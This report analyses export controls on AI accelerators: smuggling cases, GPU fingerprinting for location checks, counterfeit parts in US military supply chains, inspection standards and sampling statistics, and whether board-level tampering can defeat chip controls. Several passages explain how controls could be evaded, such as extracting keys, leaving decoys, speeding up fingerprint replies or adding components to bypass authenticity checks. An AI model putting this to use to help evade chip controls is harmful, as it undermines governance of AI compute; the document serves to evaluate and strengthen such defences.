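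Both schemes targeted records and visual checks. The court documents do not describe anyone altering a processor or its board, and neither scheme required it. The cases are therefore strong evidence against relying on labels and paperwork, but it is less clear what they imply about controls inside the chip.

Perhaps smugglers lack the skill to do more. The people in the New Jersey warehouse were hired to apply stickers, and the replicas in the Supermicro-related case didn't work. The buyers who sent six inspectors to check a $30 million shipment gave them photographs. These methods require knowledge of logistics and paperwork, and a control that required skill in electronics or cryptography to defeat might stop the people who use them.

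But the smugglers also had no reason to do more, since the processors would run for any owner. The Supermicro-related indictment suggests that the defendants did only what each check required. They allegedly produced leases when compliance staff asked about data-centre space, and replicas when inspectors wanted to see servers. Thousands of replicas must have taken considerable money and effort, so the defendants would probably have paid for technical help if they had needed it.

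The lack of a reason seems the better explanation, because it would account for the smugglers' behaviour whether or not they had the skill. The people who move chips also don't have to alter them themselves. A broker could deliver a locked processor to Shenzhen, where repair shops already work on H100s, and leave the problem to the buyer. American prosecutors would be unlikely to see that work. They learned about the relabelling because it happened in New Jersey, and about the dummy servers because the defendants had to show them to inspectors.

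Smuggled chips that carried a working control would be better evidence of what the workshops can do, especially if investigators could find out how many still ran and what their owners had done to them.

### Identifying GPUs by their fingerprints

A secret key would have exposed a dummy server, but a smuggler with a good enough laboratory might be able to extract the key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its existing attestation system to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. An attacker who extracted a chip's key could move the chip and leave behind a decoy that uses the key to pass as the original. Tee and Happel propose identifying the GPU by physical differences that arise in manufacturing, so that there would be no key to steal.

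*DRAWNAPART* (2022) had already shown that such differences exist, and used variations in speed among a GPU's execution units as a signature for tracking devices. Tee and Happel's method, which builds on later work by another group, makes the GPU's processing units race one another. Each unit reads a shared counter and adds one to it, so the numbers they read show the order in which they arrived. That order varies between GPUs. The program repeats the race many times and combines the results into a fingerprint.

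If each GPU had only one fingerprint, its owner could record it and send it again after moving the chip. The program therefore takes a number called a seed, which changes the delays and the choice of threads in each race. Before a GPU is sold, the manufacturer or regulator would record its fingerprints for many seeds. Later, a trusted server would send one of those seeds, compare the reply with the record, and measure how long the reply took to arrive.

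Tee and Happel tested the method on 24 H200s rented through a cloud provider. They ran the program ten times on each GPU for each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the record and the other two as new measurements to identify. The closest match in the record belonged to the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 97.3 to 99.5. Taking the better match from a pair of runs raised this to 100 per cent, with an interval of 98.5 to 100.

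These are good results for software that needs no change to the chip, but the test covered only 24 GPUs. Hsu's Lenovo order alone contained 2,400. An error rate of 1.5 per cent, which the interval for paired runs still allows, would misidentify 36 of them. The true number could be higher, because two GPUs are more likely to have similar fingerprints when more are on record. The test also matched fingerprints only to known GPUs. A regulator would have to decide whether a reply came from the expected GPU or from a device that had never been on record, and a search for the closest match would return a recorded GPU in either case.

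The fingerprints would also have to stay recognisable for years. Tee and Happel say they still need to test whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature. For smuggled and repaired hardware, it would be useful to know whether a GPU keeps its fingerprint after a workshop moves it to another board with different power circuits and cooling. If it doesn't, a legitimate repair could be mistaken for a substitution.

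Recording the fingerprints would also take time. Each run lasted about 2.9 seconds, and every check needs a new seed. With eight runs per seed, as in the test, recording enough fingerprints for five years of weekly checks would take about 1.7 hours per GPU, and recording enough for daily checks would take nearly 12. Chips already in smugglers' hands would have no trustworthy record.

The greatest uncertainty is about security, because nobody in the test was trying to cheat. The method works only if an attacker can't simulate a GPU or speed up the program enough to hide a move. Finishing a 2.9-second run just one per cent early would give the owner 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel about 4,350 kilometres and back. A faster version of the fingerprinting program might work on every GPU of the same model, whereas a key extracted from one chip lets an attacker impersonate only that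 chip, unless the same flaw exposes the others. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an attacker could never be sure of having beaten them all.

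## Counterfeit parts in military supply chains

Altered electronics have been documented for longer in the American defence industry than in the AI chip trade. Defence customers are also more demanding, since soldiers may die if equipment fails. Contractors test what they buy, but altered parts have still ended up in missile computers, aircraft and military networks.

The Defense Department and its contractors call a part "counterfeit" if it is fake or if it is used but sold as new. A typical counterfeit is a real chip salvaged from scrap and re-marked with a later date or a higher grade. Testing laboratories call such parts "suspect counterfeit" because, by industry convention, only the manufacturer can declare a part counterfeit.

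### The Senate inquiry

In March 2011 the Senate Armed Services Committee announced an investigation into counterfeit electronics in military equipment. Its main public evidence is the record of a hearing that November, *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2012). Committee staff asked some large contractors, and some of the companies that test parts for them, to list the suspected counterfeits they had found over two years. The companies reported about 1,800 cases, involving about a million parts in total.

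The staff traced about 100 of these cases through the supply chain. More than 70 per cent led to China, and most of the rest to places in Canada and Britain known for reselling Chinese parts. The committee published its final report, *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain*, in May 2012.

Some parts changed hands many times. One batch of transistors from a company in Shenzhen ended up in night-vision and targeting systems for a Navy helicopter. The batch passed through distributors in Britain and California to a Massachusetts company, which sent it to a recycler as scrap in a 72-pound load of surplus parts. The recycler sold the transistors as new to a supplier of the defence contractor Raytheon. Two other customers later turned down parts from the same batch, and a laboratory warned the recycler that they were probably counterfeit. The recycler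 did not tell Raytheon's supplier, and Raytheon learned of the problem from the committee.

Contractors buy from such sources because military equipment outlasts the parts in it. An executive of the contractor L-3 Communications told the committee that systems often stay in service for 25 to 40 years, and that defence and civil aerospace account for less than 1.5 per cent of semiconductor sales. Chipmakers have little reason to keep making old parts for such a small market. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Hidden Dangers of Chop-Shop Electronics*, sellers can get a good price for a salvaged chip as a spare for an expensive system with a long life, while salvaging one for a cheap calculator is hardly worth the trouble.

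### Memory chips in missiles and aircraft

The Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) system fires interceptors at ballistic missiles. In September 2010 the Missile Defense Agency learned that the interceptors' mission computers contained suspect memory chips. A subcontractor, Orbital, had bought a large batch, and one chip out of several hundred failed an electrical test. The agency's director, Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, appears to have described the same case in written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The batch contained more than 1,700 chips from an unauthorised distributor, with mixed production dates and signs of previous use. Almost 800 were already in assembled hardware.

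O'Reilly's spoken testimony suggests that these 800 chips were in 50 mission computers, one of which had already flown in a test. According to the agency, the missile would probably have failed if the chips had. Replacing the chips cost $2.74 million, or about $3,400 each. The government paid because its ten-year-old contract with Lockheed Martin had no clause making the company responsible. O'Reilly said the agency might still reduce the company's award fee.

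The agency knew of no missile failure caused by a counterfeit. O'Reilly worried that a used chip could pass a test and still be near the end of its life, or have hidden damage from the heat used to remove it from its old board.

The suspect parts in the C-130J, a Lockheed Martin military transport aircraft, were memory chips in the cockpit displays. L-3 Display Systems, a division of L-3 Communications, made the displays with chips from a California distributor, which had bought them from Hong Dark Electronic Trade in Shenzhen. An outside laboratory had tested the chips and passed them as authentic.

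In November 2010 L-3 noticed that the chips' failure rate in its own facilities had risen from 8.5 to 27 per cent. One had also failed on an aircraft in service that June. L-3 sent samples for further tests, and this time the laboratory concluded that they were suspect counterfeits. According to *Combating Counterfeit Components in the DoD Supply Chain* (Wagner, 2019), they were Samsung chips from the 1990s that a company in China had recycled and remarked. Samsung said that nobody could predict how reliable such used parts would be.

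By then L-3 had put chips from the suspect batch into more than 500 displays for the C-130J, two other transport aircraft and a Marine Corps helicopter. WSB-TV, a television station in Georgia, where Lockheed builds the C-130J, reports that L-3 warned Lockheed about 400 displays and that the Senate committee criticised how the company handled the discovery.

L-3 told the committee that it had seen no abnormal failures on one of the other transports, the C-27J, and that it planned to replace the chips there during routine maintenance. This offers only limited reassurance, because the Air Force had received just 11 C-27Js and the worst chips may have failed before the displays left the factory. Hong Dark had also supplied L-3 with other parts, more than 28,000 in all. By the time of the hearing, L-3 had identified at least 14,000 of these as suspect and did not know whether the rest were authentic.

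A third case began in December 2009, when an ice detector failed on a Boeing P-8A, a Navy patrol aircraft. A chip had fallen out of its socket. The detector's manufacturer, BAE Systems, found that the chip and dozens of others from the same batch were used parts that someone had probably sanded down and re-marked. BAE had bought about 300 of them from a California company called Tandex Test Labs. AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012) reports that seven detectors with suspect chips went into commercial 737s.

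All three discoveries began with a malfunction. If the chips had worked reliably, they might well have stayed in place, so the known cases probably overrepresent bad workmanship.

### The GAO's test purchases

The committee also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to try buying military-grade parts online. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes how investigators invented a company and applied to join three trading platforms. Two accepted it, and none contacted its references.

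The investigators asked for new parts in their original packaging. They bought from the first seller, among those with the lowest prices, that gave them enough information to complete the purchase. They made 16 purchases of three kinds:

- Seven were for rare or obsolete parts with genuine part numbers.
- Five were for parts with genuine part numbers but production dates after the manufacturer had stopped making them.
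- Four were for parts with invented part numbers.

None of the 16 purchases produced a legitimate part. SMT Corporation, an American parts distributor with a testing laboratory, examined the 12 with genuine part numbers and judged all of them suspect counterfeits. One purchase was supposed to contain memory chips of a type used in at least 41 weapons systems, but the two samples that SMT opened contained dies from a competing manufacturer. The GAO did not have the other four purchases tested, because no authentic version of those parts existed.

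All 16 orders failed, but the GAO warned that its sample could not show how common counterfeiting was. Nine of the orders were traps that no honest seller could have filled. The other seven were for rare parts at the lowest prices, where a buyer would expect the most counterfeits. All 16 purchases came from sellers in China, although 62 of the 396 sellers who replied were in other countries.

The results show that a buyer who shopped by price could easily end up with counterfeits. Forty sellers offered to supply parts that had never existed. SMT competes with such sellers and so had an interest in the outcome, but the manufacturers independently confirmed that some of the dates on the parts were impossible.

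### Altered Cisco equipment

Most counterfeits in the Senate inquiry only had to look right and pass ordinary tests. The equipment in *United States v. Aksoy* more closely resembles an AI accelerator with a disabled control, because the counterfeiters also defeated checks the manufacturer had built in.

Onur Aksoy, a Florida businessman, ran at least 19 companies and about 25 online shops that sold counterfeit Cisco networking equipment. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024), he imported tens of thousands of devices from China and Hong Kong, typically older or cheaper models that counterfeiters had modified to pass for new, more expensive ones. The department says the counterfeiters often added components to bypass Cisco's checks for valid software licences and authentic hardware.

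Aksoy's customers included hospitals, schools and government agencies. Investigators also found the devices in classified information systems and in systems that supported F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters, Apache helicopters, P-8 patrol aircraft and B-52 bombers. Some were in flight simulators, and the department does not say that any flew on an aircraft.

The business took in more than $100 million and continued despite years of enforcement. Between 2014 and 2022, American customs officers seized about 180 shipments bound for Aksoy's companies, and Aksoy often kept ordering from the same supplier after a seizure. Cisco sent seven letters demanding that the sales stop and received forged documents in reply to at least two.

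Aksoy pleaded guilty in June 2023 to conspiracy and mail fraud, and in May 2024 a judge sentenced Aksoy to 78 months in prison. The plea agreement requires Aksoy to pay Cisco $100 million in restitution and, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General, to forfeit $15 million.

Unlike the reports on rebuilt graphics cards, this case shows that workshops repeatedly tampered with circuit boards to defeat a manufacturer's authenticity check, and did so for a large commercial supplier. The department does not say how many devices had the added components, and many of the devices failed or malfunctioned. It also describes Cisco's checks as part of the software, so defeating them does not show that a workshop could imitate a secret key inside an accelerator's die.

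### Rules on purchasing and reporting

In December 2011, weeks after the November hearing, President Obama signed an act requiring the Pentagon to develop ways of tracing and testing parts, according to Nextgov's *More than a million fake parts suspected in defense supply system* (2012). Section 818 of the act, which deals with counterfeits, puts much of the responsibility on contractors.

A detailed purchasing rule followed in May 2014. As Wagner outlines it, contractors should buy only from original manufacturers or from suppliers that get their parts exclusively from those manufacturers. They should also keep records that trace each part through the supply chain, inspect and test parts, quarantine and report suspected counterfeits, and pass the same requirements to their subcontractors.

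The Missile Defense Agency had adopted a similar policy in June 2009. Its contractors needed approval to buy from an independent distributor, and under new contracts they had to pay to replace counterfeits if they broke the rule. The agency had found seven incidents since 2006, involving about 1,300 parts, all from unauthorised distributors. It had also inspected 51 such distributors and rated 61 per cent of them moderate or high risk.

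Reporting was weaker. Contractors and officials can warn one another about bad parts through the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP). According to Russell's *Counterfeit Electronic Parts Controls in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2015), a 1986 military standard made participation voluntary unless a contract required it. Contractors were reluctant to report faulty parts, which might raise doubts about their quality control or their suppliers. AIN reports that GIDEP received only 271 reports of suspected counterfeits in 2009 and 2010, while the committee found 1,800 cases in the same two years.

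Some companies were also slow to tell their customers. BAE told Boeing about the suspect chips in the ice detectors in January 2010, but Boeing did not tell the Navy until August 2011. L-3's display division promptly told its own customer about the memory chips, but the Air Force did not learn that its C-27Js were affected until September 2011, nearly a year after the discovery. The L-3 division that dealt with the Air Force said it had learned of the problem from the committee.

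Russell argued in 2015 that the new rules were still inadequate because they were designed to catch counterfeits that had already reached the customer. This claim was hard to test with incident counts, because a rule that makes companies inspect and report more may raise the number of reported incidents even while the number of counterfeits falls.

### How common counterfeits are

The broadest count comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls on AI chips. It surveyed 387 companies and organisations in the military supply chain, which had detected 3,868 counterfeit incidents in 2005 and 9,356 in 2008. These figures are old, as are those from the Senate inquiry, which end in 2010, so both are a poor guide to how many counterfeits reach the military now.

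The counts do not show what share of parts were counterfeit, even for the period they cover. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many parts the companies bought and how many of those they checked. The million suspect parts in the Senate inquiry might be a large or a tiny share of the parts bought. The companies also looked hardest at parts that had failed or had come from doubtful sellers, rather than checking at random, and they could not count the counterfeits that passed inspection.

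Counting by case is also a problem, because one case might be a single chip and another a batch of thousands. The Senate cases averaged about 560 parts each. Many of the parts were only suspected of being counterfeit, so some may have been genuine. The rise between 2005 and 2008 could mean that counterfeiting more than doubled, that companies got better at noticing it, or some of both.

The estimate that up to 15 per cent of the military's spare microchips are counterfeit goes back at least to *Dangerous Fakes* (2008), a BusinessWeek article that quoted Robert Ernst, who led research on counterfeit parts for a Navy programme on ageing aircraft. Brian Toohey, the president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, used the figure in testimony to the Senate committee three years later. People who repeat it often leave out "up to" and apply it to all spare parts.

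| Year | Source | Share said to be counterfeit | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Ernst, in *Dangerous Fakes* | as many as 15% | spare and replacement microchips |
| 2011 | Toohey, written testimony | as many as 15% | spare and replacement semiconductors |
| 2011 | Toohey, spoken testimony | as many as 15% | all spare and replacement parts |
| 2019 | Wagner | 15% | spare and replacement parts |

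Toohey attributed the estimate to "experts" but cited only the BusinessWeek article, and Wagner cited only Toohey, so all four versions come from one official's estimate. Ernst was well placed to make it, and it may have been reasonable for old microchips that contractors could no longer buy from the manufacturer. But it was neither a measured rate nor an estimate for all spare parts, many of which are not electronic. Toohey's association also had an interest in a high figure, because it wanted the military to buy critical parts only from authorised distributors.

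Russell cites a much lower estimate from the chip supplier Rochester Electronics, that counterfeits make up more than 2 per cent of the semiconductor market. Both figures could be right, because the market as a whole consists mostly of newer chips that are easy to buy from authorised sellers. Neither measures the number of altered AI accelerators.

### Deceived buyers and willing buyers

A military contractor that buys a counterfeit part is a victim and usually wants to find the fraud, whereas the buyer of a smuggled accelerator is a willing party. If the chip had a control, this buyer might pay a workshop to remove it, and they would be deceiving the manufacturer and the government.

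Most of the military's defences would therefore be of little use against altered accelerators. Rules about buying from authorised sellers protect buyers who want genuine parts, but a smuggler's customers deliberately avoid those sellers. Officials also can't expect customers to report alterations they have paid for, given that Boeing took a year and a half to tell the Navy about chips it had not wanted. Rules on tracing parts might still work for exporters and data-centre companies outside China.

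A malfunction would not expose the alteration to the government either, because the owner of a faulty accelerator would complain to the workshop. Officials would also find it harder to examine the hardware than BAE did, since BAE had the suspect chips and an American official can't walk into a Chinese data centre and open a server.

The poor reliability of counterfeit military parts may not carry over to altered accelerators. A seller who is deceiving the customer needs a part to look right only until the sale is complete, but a workshop with willing customers has to supply hardware that works if it wants them to come back. Removing a chip from a board can damage it in either case. However, a failed accelerator interrupts a calculation rather than endangering lives, as a failed interceptor might, so a willing buyer can accept the risk of damage in return for a lower price.

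The evidence about workshops' abilities carries over much better, because a technician needs the same skills whether or not the customer knows about the work. Aksoy's customers did not know their equipment had been altered, but the added components would have defeated Cisco's checks just as well if they had known. The case is therefore evidence against controls that depend on separate components or on software that a workshop can bypass.

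Counterfeiters in defence supply chains also do this kind of work for very little money per part. Russell reproduces Bureau of Industry and Security survey data in which most counterfeited parts cost $10 or less. If salvaging and remarking such cheap parts is profitable, an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars could justify far more labour.

Long chains of brokers hid the origin of the transistors in the Navy helicopter's targeting system, and they can also hide the destination of a smuggled chip. In the military cases, investigators could start from a suspect part and a cooperative customer. With an altered accelerator they might have neither, so counts of known alterations would probably miss an even larger share of cases than the military counts do.

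## How well inspection finds altered parts

Inspectors could miss altered AI accelerators, just as a laboratory at first passed L-3's suspect display chips as authentic. The case against chip-level controls assumes that many alterations would go unnoticed or unpunished. Most detection research covers counterfeit components like L-3's, and only some of it applies to a graphics processor on a board.

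### Seven types of counterfeit

AS6171, a widely used standard for testing suspect parts, comes from the engineering body SAE International. It distinguishes seven types of counterfeit:

- Recycled parts are used parts that someone sells as new.
- Remarked parts carry false markings.
- Overproduced parts come from a factory that made more than the designer ordered and sold the surplus.
- Defective parts reached the market although they did not meet the manufacturer's specification.
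- Cloned parts are copies by a manufacturer with no right to make them.
- Falsely documented parts come with papers that misstate what they are or where they came from.
- Tampered parts behave differently from the original because someone deliberately altered them.

Inspection is designed mainly to catch recycled and remarked parts, which often show signs of earlier use or of new markings over old ones. In *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance*, Tehranipoor (2018) put recycled parts at more than 80 per cent of all counterfeits and criticised the standards of the time for dealing only with recycling and remarking. Tests can also expose clones. *Do Cloned Parts Exist in the Market?*, by Snider and Heinichen, explains that cloners work from a reverse-engineered original or from misused design data, and that the copy may differ in ways a laboratory can find. Overproduced parts are harder to spot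 because they may come off the same production line as authorised ones. The best check for false documents is the manufacturer's own records.

A smuggled H100 with a false label would count as remarked, and a GPU salvaged from a dead board and sold as new would count as recycled. If a workshop disabled a chip's control, the chip would count as tampered. *SAE AS6171* (Azarian, 2022) lists the "defeat of security measures" among the possible effects of tampering.

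Inspectors have had the least guidance on tampering. Azarian, who chaired the committee responsible for the AS6171 standard, said in 2022 that the current release did not cover it. SAE International's *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016), which rates how well a set of tests would catch counterfeits, also leaves it out. In *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year*, Das (2026) reported in April that a full update of the standard was in progress and would add defects caused by tampering. One of the new methods, netlist assurance, reconstructs a chip's circuit design from the physical part and looks for behaviour the designer did not intend. It could find a hidden circuit inside a die, but not a change to the board around a genuine die.

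### What each test can show

Tehranipoor uses five samples of a chip to illustrate the value of combining tests. The samples looked alike in photographs, apart from scratches on two. An X-ray showed that one sample contained a different die and different internal wires. A three-dimensional scan then showed that the same sample lacked a connection, possibly because it was a different grade.

| Test | What it can show | Time and equipment | Does it destroy the part? |
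|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | False markings, resurfaced packages, damaged contacts, wrong dimensions | Quick enough to apply to a whole batch, with closer inspection of a sample | No, though solvent checks can mark a few samples |
| X-ray imaging | A missing or different die, broken or missing internal wires | Imaging equipment, and preferably a genuine part for comparison | No |
| X-ray fluorescence | The metals in the contacts | A handheld or laboratory instrument | No for outer surfaces, yes for internal materials |
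| Acoustic microscopy | Cracks, gaps and layers that have separated | A special microscope, with the part in liquid | No |
| Opening the package | The maker's marks, part number and design year on the die | A specialist laboratory | Yes |
| Electrical tests | Whether the part works within its specification | From a quick check to ten days of continuous operation for space-grade parts | Usually no |

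The most conclusive methods are too slow for routine use. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) reports that advanced X-ray scans and destructive analysis take days to weeks per device. Laboratories therefore reserve them for small samples and parts that already look suspicious. Ordinary functional tests are fast but offer almost no protection against changes that don't affect a part's normal inputs and outputs.

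This is a serious weakness when looking for altered accelerators, because the buyer wants a processor that still calculates correctly. An inspector who could switch the machine on might do better by testing the control itself, for example by checking whether an accelerator keeps running after its licence expires.

### How the standard chooses tests

The approach behind AS6171 draws heavily on a framework that Ujjwal Guin, Daniel DiMase and Mark Tehranipoor published in 2014. They classified counterfeits, listed the defects that each type might show, and estimated how confidently each test could find each defect. A laboratory could then choose a set of tests that covered as many defects as possible within its limits on time and cost. The framework also identified defects that a set of tests would miss entirely or probably miss.

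SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* has a similar structure and lists 69 defects, from broken internal wires to "ghost" traces of earlier markings. The amount of testing depends on how doubtful the supplier is, what the part does, and how much harm its failure could cause. The standard exempts parts bought directly from a trustworthy authorised supplier with records back to the manufacturer, so in ordinary commerce nobody would use it on a new accelerator from an authorised seller. The tests would matter later, once the chip's history was in doubt.

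For a complex part of moderate risk, Azarian gives a target confidence of 65 per cent. This is an average across possible defects, so it isn't the chance of catching a counterfeit. If a part had three defects and the tests had an independent 65 per cent chance of finding each one, they would catch the part 96 per cent of the time. They would miss a part with a single defect 35 per cent of the time, and would always miss a counterfeit with none of the listed defects. In 2022 Azarian wrote that the field still needed unbiased data on how well the tests detect counterfeits of varying workmanship, so the confidence figures also needed better evidence.

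### A blind study of counterfeit detection

The Center for Advanced Life Cycle Engineering (CALCE) at the University of Maryland had already begun to collect such data. It ran a blind study from 2019 to December 2020 for the Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency. It worked with SMT Corporation, which had examined the GAO's test purchases.

Richman (2022) describes how the organisers gave laboratories authentic and counterfeit examples of eleven parts. The laboratories ran the AS6171 tests on five of these, which included recycled or remarked parts and clones, and recorded which of the 69 defects they found with each test. Other participants tried machine vision and side-channel methods, which measure unintended signals from a chip, such as variations in its power use.

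Richman, Azarian and colleagues (2025) published the results of the AS6171 tests in *Analysis of Standards-Based Counterfeit Microelectronics Detection Methods*. They describe these as the first quantitative data on counterfeit testing, including how individual methods performed. The tests effectively detected remarked and cloned parts. According to Richman's 2022 summary, visual inspection was particularly effective across all the parts. This is encouraging because visual inspection is also one of the cheapest methods.

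Electrical tests found less. *Degradation Assessment of Microelectronic Devices Using Side-Channel Power Modulation Analysis* (Richman, 2026) reports that only two of the five counterfeit part numbers had electrical characteristics outside their specifications. Such tests can miss counterfeits because a recycled part may still work properly and a good clone is designed to work like the original.

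Clones were the greater worry for the future. Some showed nothing unusual under several kinds of inspection. Two of the cloned part numbers had few defects, all of which a counterfeiter could have corrected. The laboratories seem to have caught these clones partly because the counterfeiters were careless, so the same tests might miss better copies.

Laboratories also differed substantially in the defects they reported, and earlier trials at several laboratories had found similar inconsistencies. Richman concluded that the tests work so long as a laboratory follows the standard, but much of the testing depends on an inspector's judgement. A government that relied on inspection would therefore have to check the inspectors' work.

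The side-channel results look better still. Richman reports that three systems that measure power use were 97 per cent accurate overall, and that one of them was 100 per cent accurate. The parts ranged from logic gates and voltage regulators to a programmable chip. However, each laboratory received a different set of parts for these tests, so the scores do not show which system is best. The machine-vision systems accurately recognised parts that their operators had registered earlier. Both methods would suit a manufacturer that could record each accelerator before it left the factory.

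In later experiments, Richman tested 25 samples of each of 12 simple parts. All the parts were genuine, and Richman used differences between versions as a proxy for counterfeiting. The power-based method perfectly separated two manufacturers' versions of one logic gate at all ten voltage settings. It perfectly separated three versions of another gate, two of them from the same manufacturer, at only five of the ten settings.

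The Maryland results are good evidence that a competent laboratory can catch many re-marked parts and clones. They are much weaker evidence that it can detect disabled controls, because Richman and colleagues tested no tampered parts. An altered accelerator could have a genuine die and markings, with the only change on the board.

### Why whole boards are harder to inspect

Testing components one by one can miss a change in how they are connected, so an inspector has to examine the whole board. Counterfeiters already sell complete boards, and Das gives a network card as an example. But the section of AS6171 on assemblies was still awaiting release in April 2026.

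*SoK*, a survey of attacks on circuit boards by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, divides detection methods into electrical measurements and imaging. Electrical methods measure properties such as impedance, which may change when someone adds or replaces a component. Imaging methods use photographs or X-rays to look for unexpected components and connections, and X-rays can reveal a component hidden between a board's layers. Researchers have assembled at least nine collections of board images to train software for this kind of inspection.

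Both approaches often compare the board with a trusted reference, known as a golden sample. These samples can be hard to obtain, and manufacturers' datasheets rarely describe a component's appearance in enough detail to replace one. This should be less of a problem for AI accelerators than for old military parts, because Nvidia could supply genuine boards if it cooperated. An inspector would still need a reference for every version of the board, and would have to distinguish alterations from the effects of temperature and normal variation between genuine boards.

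Used hardware varies even more. Thummala and colleagues note that genuine but aged parts can have electrical signatures like those of counterfeit or reworked ones. In Richman's experiments, prolonged exposure to heat and voltage changed the power signatures of genuine logic chips, and the external socket and adapter made the measurements of another component inconsistent. Many accelerators run around the clock for years, so an inspector who compared one with a new board would expect differences even if nobody had altered it.

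Legitimate repairs can leave the same traces as tampering, such as fresh solder or a part from a different batch. Suppose that 5 per cent of boards have had honest repairs, another 1 per cent have had their controls altered, and a test detects all rework without error. Only one in six of the boards it flags would have an altered control. Repair records could help explain the rest, but only if the inspector had reason to trust them.

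Nobody has established how often these methods would find a realistic alteration. Harrison and colleagues found few studies that measured how much realistic tampering disturbs a board or how well the methods detect it. They knew of no comprehensive study of how manufacturing and environmental variation affect the results. Most researchers report which of their own test cases a method caught, so a high score may only mean that the cases were easy. Harrison and colleagues recommend using cryptographic protection first, where the design allows it, and inspection for whatever that leaves unprotected.

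### What a random sample can reveal

Without a measured detection rate for altered accelerators, any calculation has to use an assumed one. If a share *a* of a large fleet has been altered, a test detects a share *d* of the altered units, and an inspector tests *n* units at random, the chance of detecting at least one is:

1 − (1 − *a* × *d*)^*n*

If 5 per cent of the units are altered and the test catches 80 per cent of those, each randomly chosen unit has a 4 per cent chance of being altered and caught. An inspector who tests 50 units then has a 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87 per cent, chance of catching at least one altered unit. If only 1 per cent of the units are altered, that chance falls to about 33 per cent, and the inspector would have to test about 250 units to restore it to 87 per cent.

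Tehranipoor gives a similar rule for visual inspection. If 116 randomly chosen parts all pass, the buyer can be 90 per cent confident that no more than 2 per cent of the batch is bad. This assumes that inspection never misses a bad part. If it missed a fifth of them, the buyer would need to inspect 143 parts for the same confidence.

Opening a sample of 50 parts is affordable when the parts are cheap, but opening 50 accelerators worth $20,000 each would destroy $1 million worth of hardware. Inspectors would have to use non-destructive tests on most of the sample, and faster tests may be wrong more often.

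False alarms are a further problem. If 1 per cent of 10,000 accelerators are altered, a test that catches 80 per cent of altered units but also flags 2 per cent of unaltered ones would flag 80 altered accelerators and 198 unaltered ones. Only about 29 per cent of the alarms would be real.

Testing a sample of 50 would therefore reveal little about the whole fleet. With the same test, a sample from an unaltered fleet would produce at least one alarm 64 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for a fleet with 1 per cent altered. An official who treated any alarm as proof of tampering would accuse many honest owners.

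Published accuracy figures can be misleading when few units are altered. *FedEDAuth* (2026), a paper on identifying counterfeit chips, cites an earlier machine-learning method that was 83 per cent accurate. If a test with that accuracy were wrong equally often about altered and unaltered units, and 1 per cent of units were altered, fewer than 5 per cent of the units it flagged would be altered.

A second test would reduce false alarms. Thummala and colleagues propose a quick power-based screen for microcontrollers, which are much simpler than AI accelerators, so that laboratories can save their slower methods for the parts it flags. In the example of 10,000 accelerators, suppose that a second test has the same error rates as the first and that their mistakes are unrelated. Of the units that failed both tests, 94 per cent would be altered, but these would include only 64 of the 100 altered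 units. The 94 per cent figure would be lower if honest repairs set off both tests.

### When the owner chooses what inspectors see

All these calculations assume that the inspector chooses at random from the whole fleet. Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 accelerators, 500 of them altered, and the owner shows inspectors only the other 9,500. The inspectors would find no altered units even if they tested all 9,500, and any alarms would be false.

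A sample can also mislead if the inspector picks units from one convenient place. If all 500 altered accelerators were in one of 20 equal-sized rooms, an inspector who tested 50 units from a single randomly chosen room would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding any. Drawing the 50 units at random from all the rooms would raise that chance to the 87 per cent calculated earlier.

To draw a proper sample, the inspector needs a complete list of the accelerators and the right to choose which ones to test. A registry could supply the list. The inspector would also have to confirm each unit's identity electronically rather than rely on serial-number stickers, which the alleged dummy servers in the Supermicro-related case also carried. Sampling could work where a government can enter the data centre, or where a cloud company has agreed to inspections as a condition of buying chips.

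Inspecting even a well-chosen sample shows the hardware's condition only on the day of the visit. Stremlau argues in *From Compliance Checklists to Cryptographic Evidence* that periodic inspections give "limited, point-in-time visibility". A workshop could alter an accelerator the day after it passed. Repeated visits would reduce that risk, but only in countries that admit inspectors.

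## What can be changed on a board and what is sealed in a chip

Inspectors would matter less if a control kept restricting the processor no matter how a workshop altered the board around it. The second premise of the argument for expecting failure would be false for such a control, because the control would not depend on anything a workshop can alter.

Harrison and colleagues, whose survey recommends cryptographic protection ahead of inspection, think that designers can usually achieve this. Their argument has three steps:

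1. Circuit boards are much cheaper and easier to alter than dies.
2. Digital chips can use cryptography to identify one another and to protect the code and data that cross the board.
3. A sound design therefore leaves little on the board worth attacking, so an attacker has to go after the die.

### Why boards are easier to alter than dies

Someone who tampers with a board can only watch or manipulate the signals that enter and leave a chip, while someone who tampers with the die can make the chip itself work differently or reveal information that it would never normally output.

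According to Harrison and colleagues, the parts an attacker has to alter are between a hundred and a million times larger on a board than on a die. The equipment for tampering with a die also costs far more to buy and run than a soldering iron and a microscope. The attacker also has to work out what to change among tens to thousands of components on a board, or among 80 billion transistors on the H100's die. *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* (2020) adds that people can solder new parts to a finished board, whereas researchers consider it infeasible to add a malicious circuit to a finished chip.

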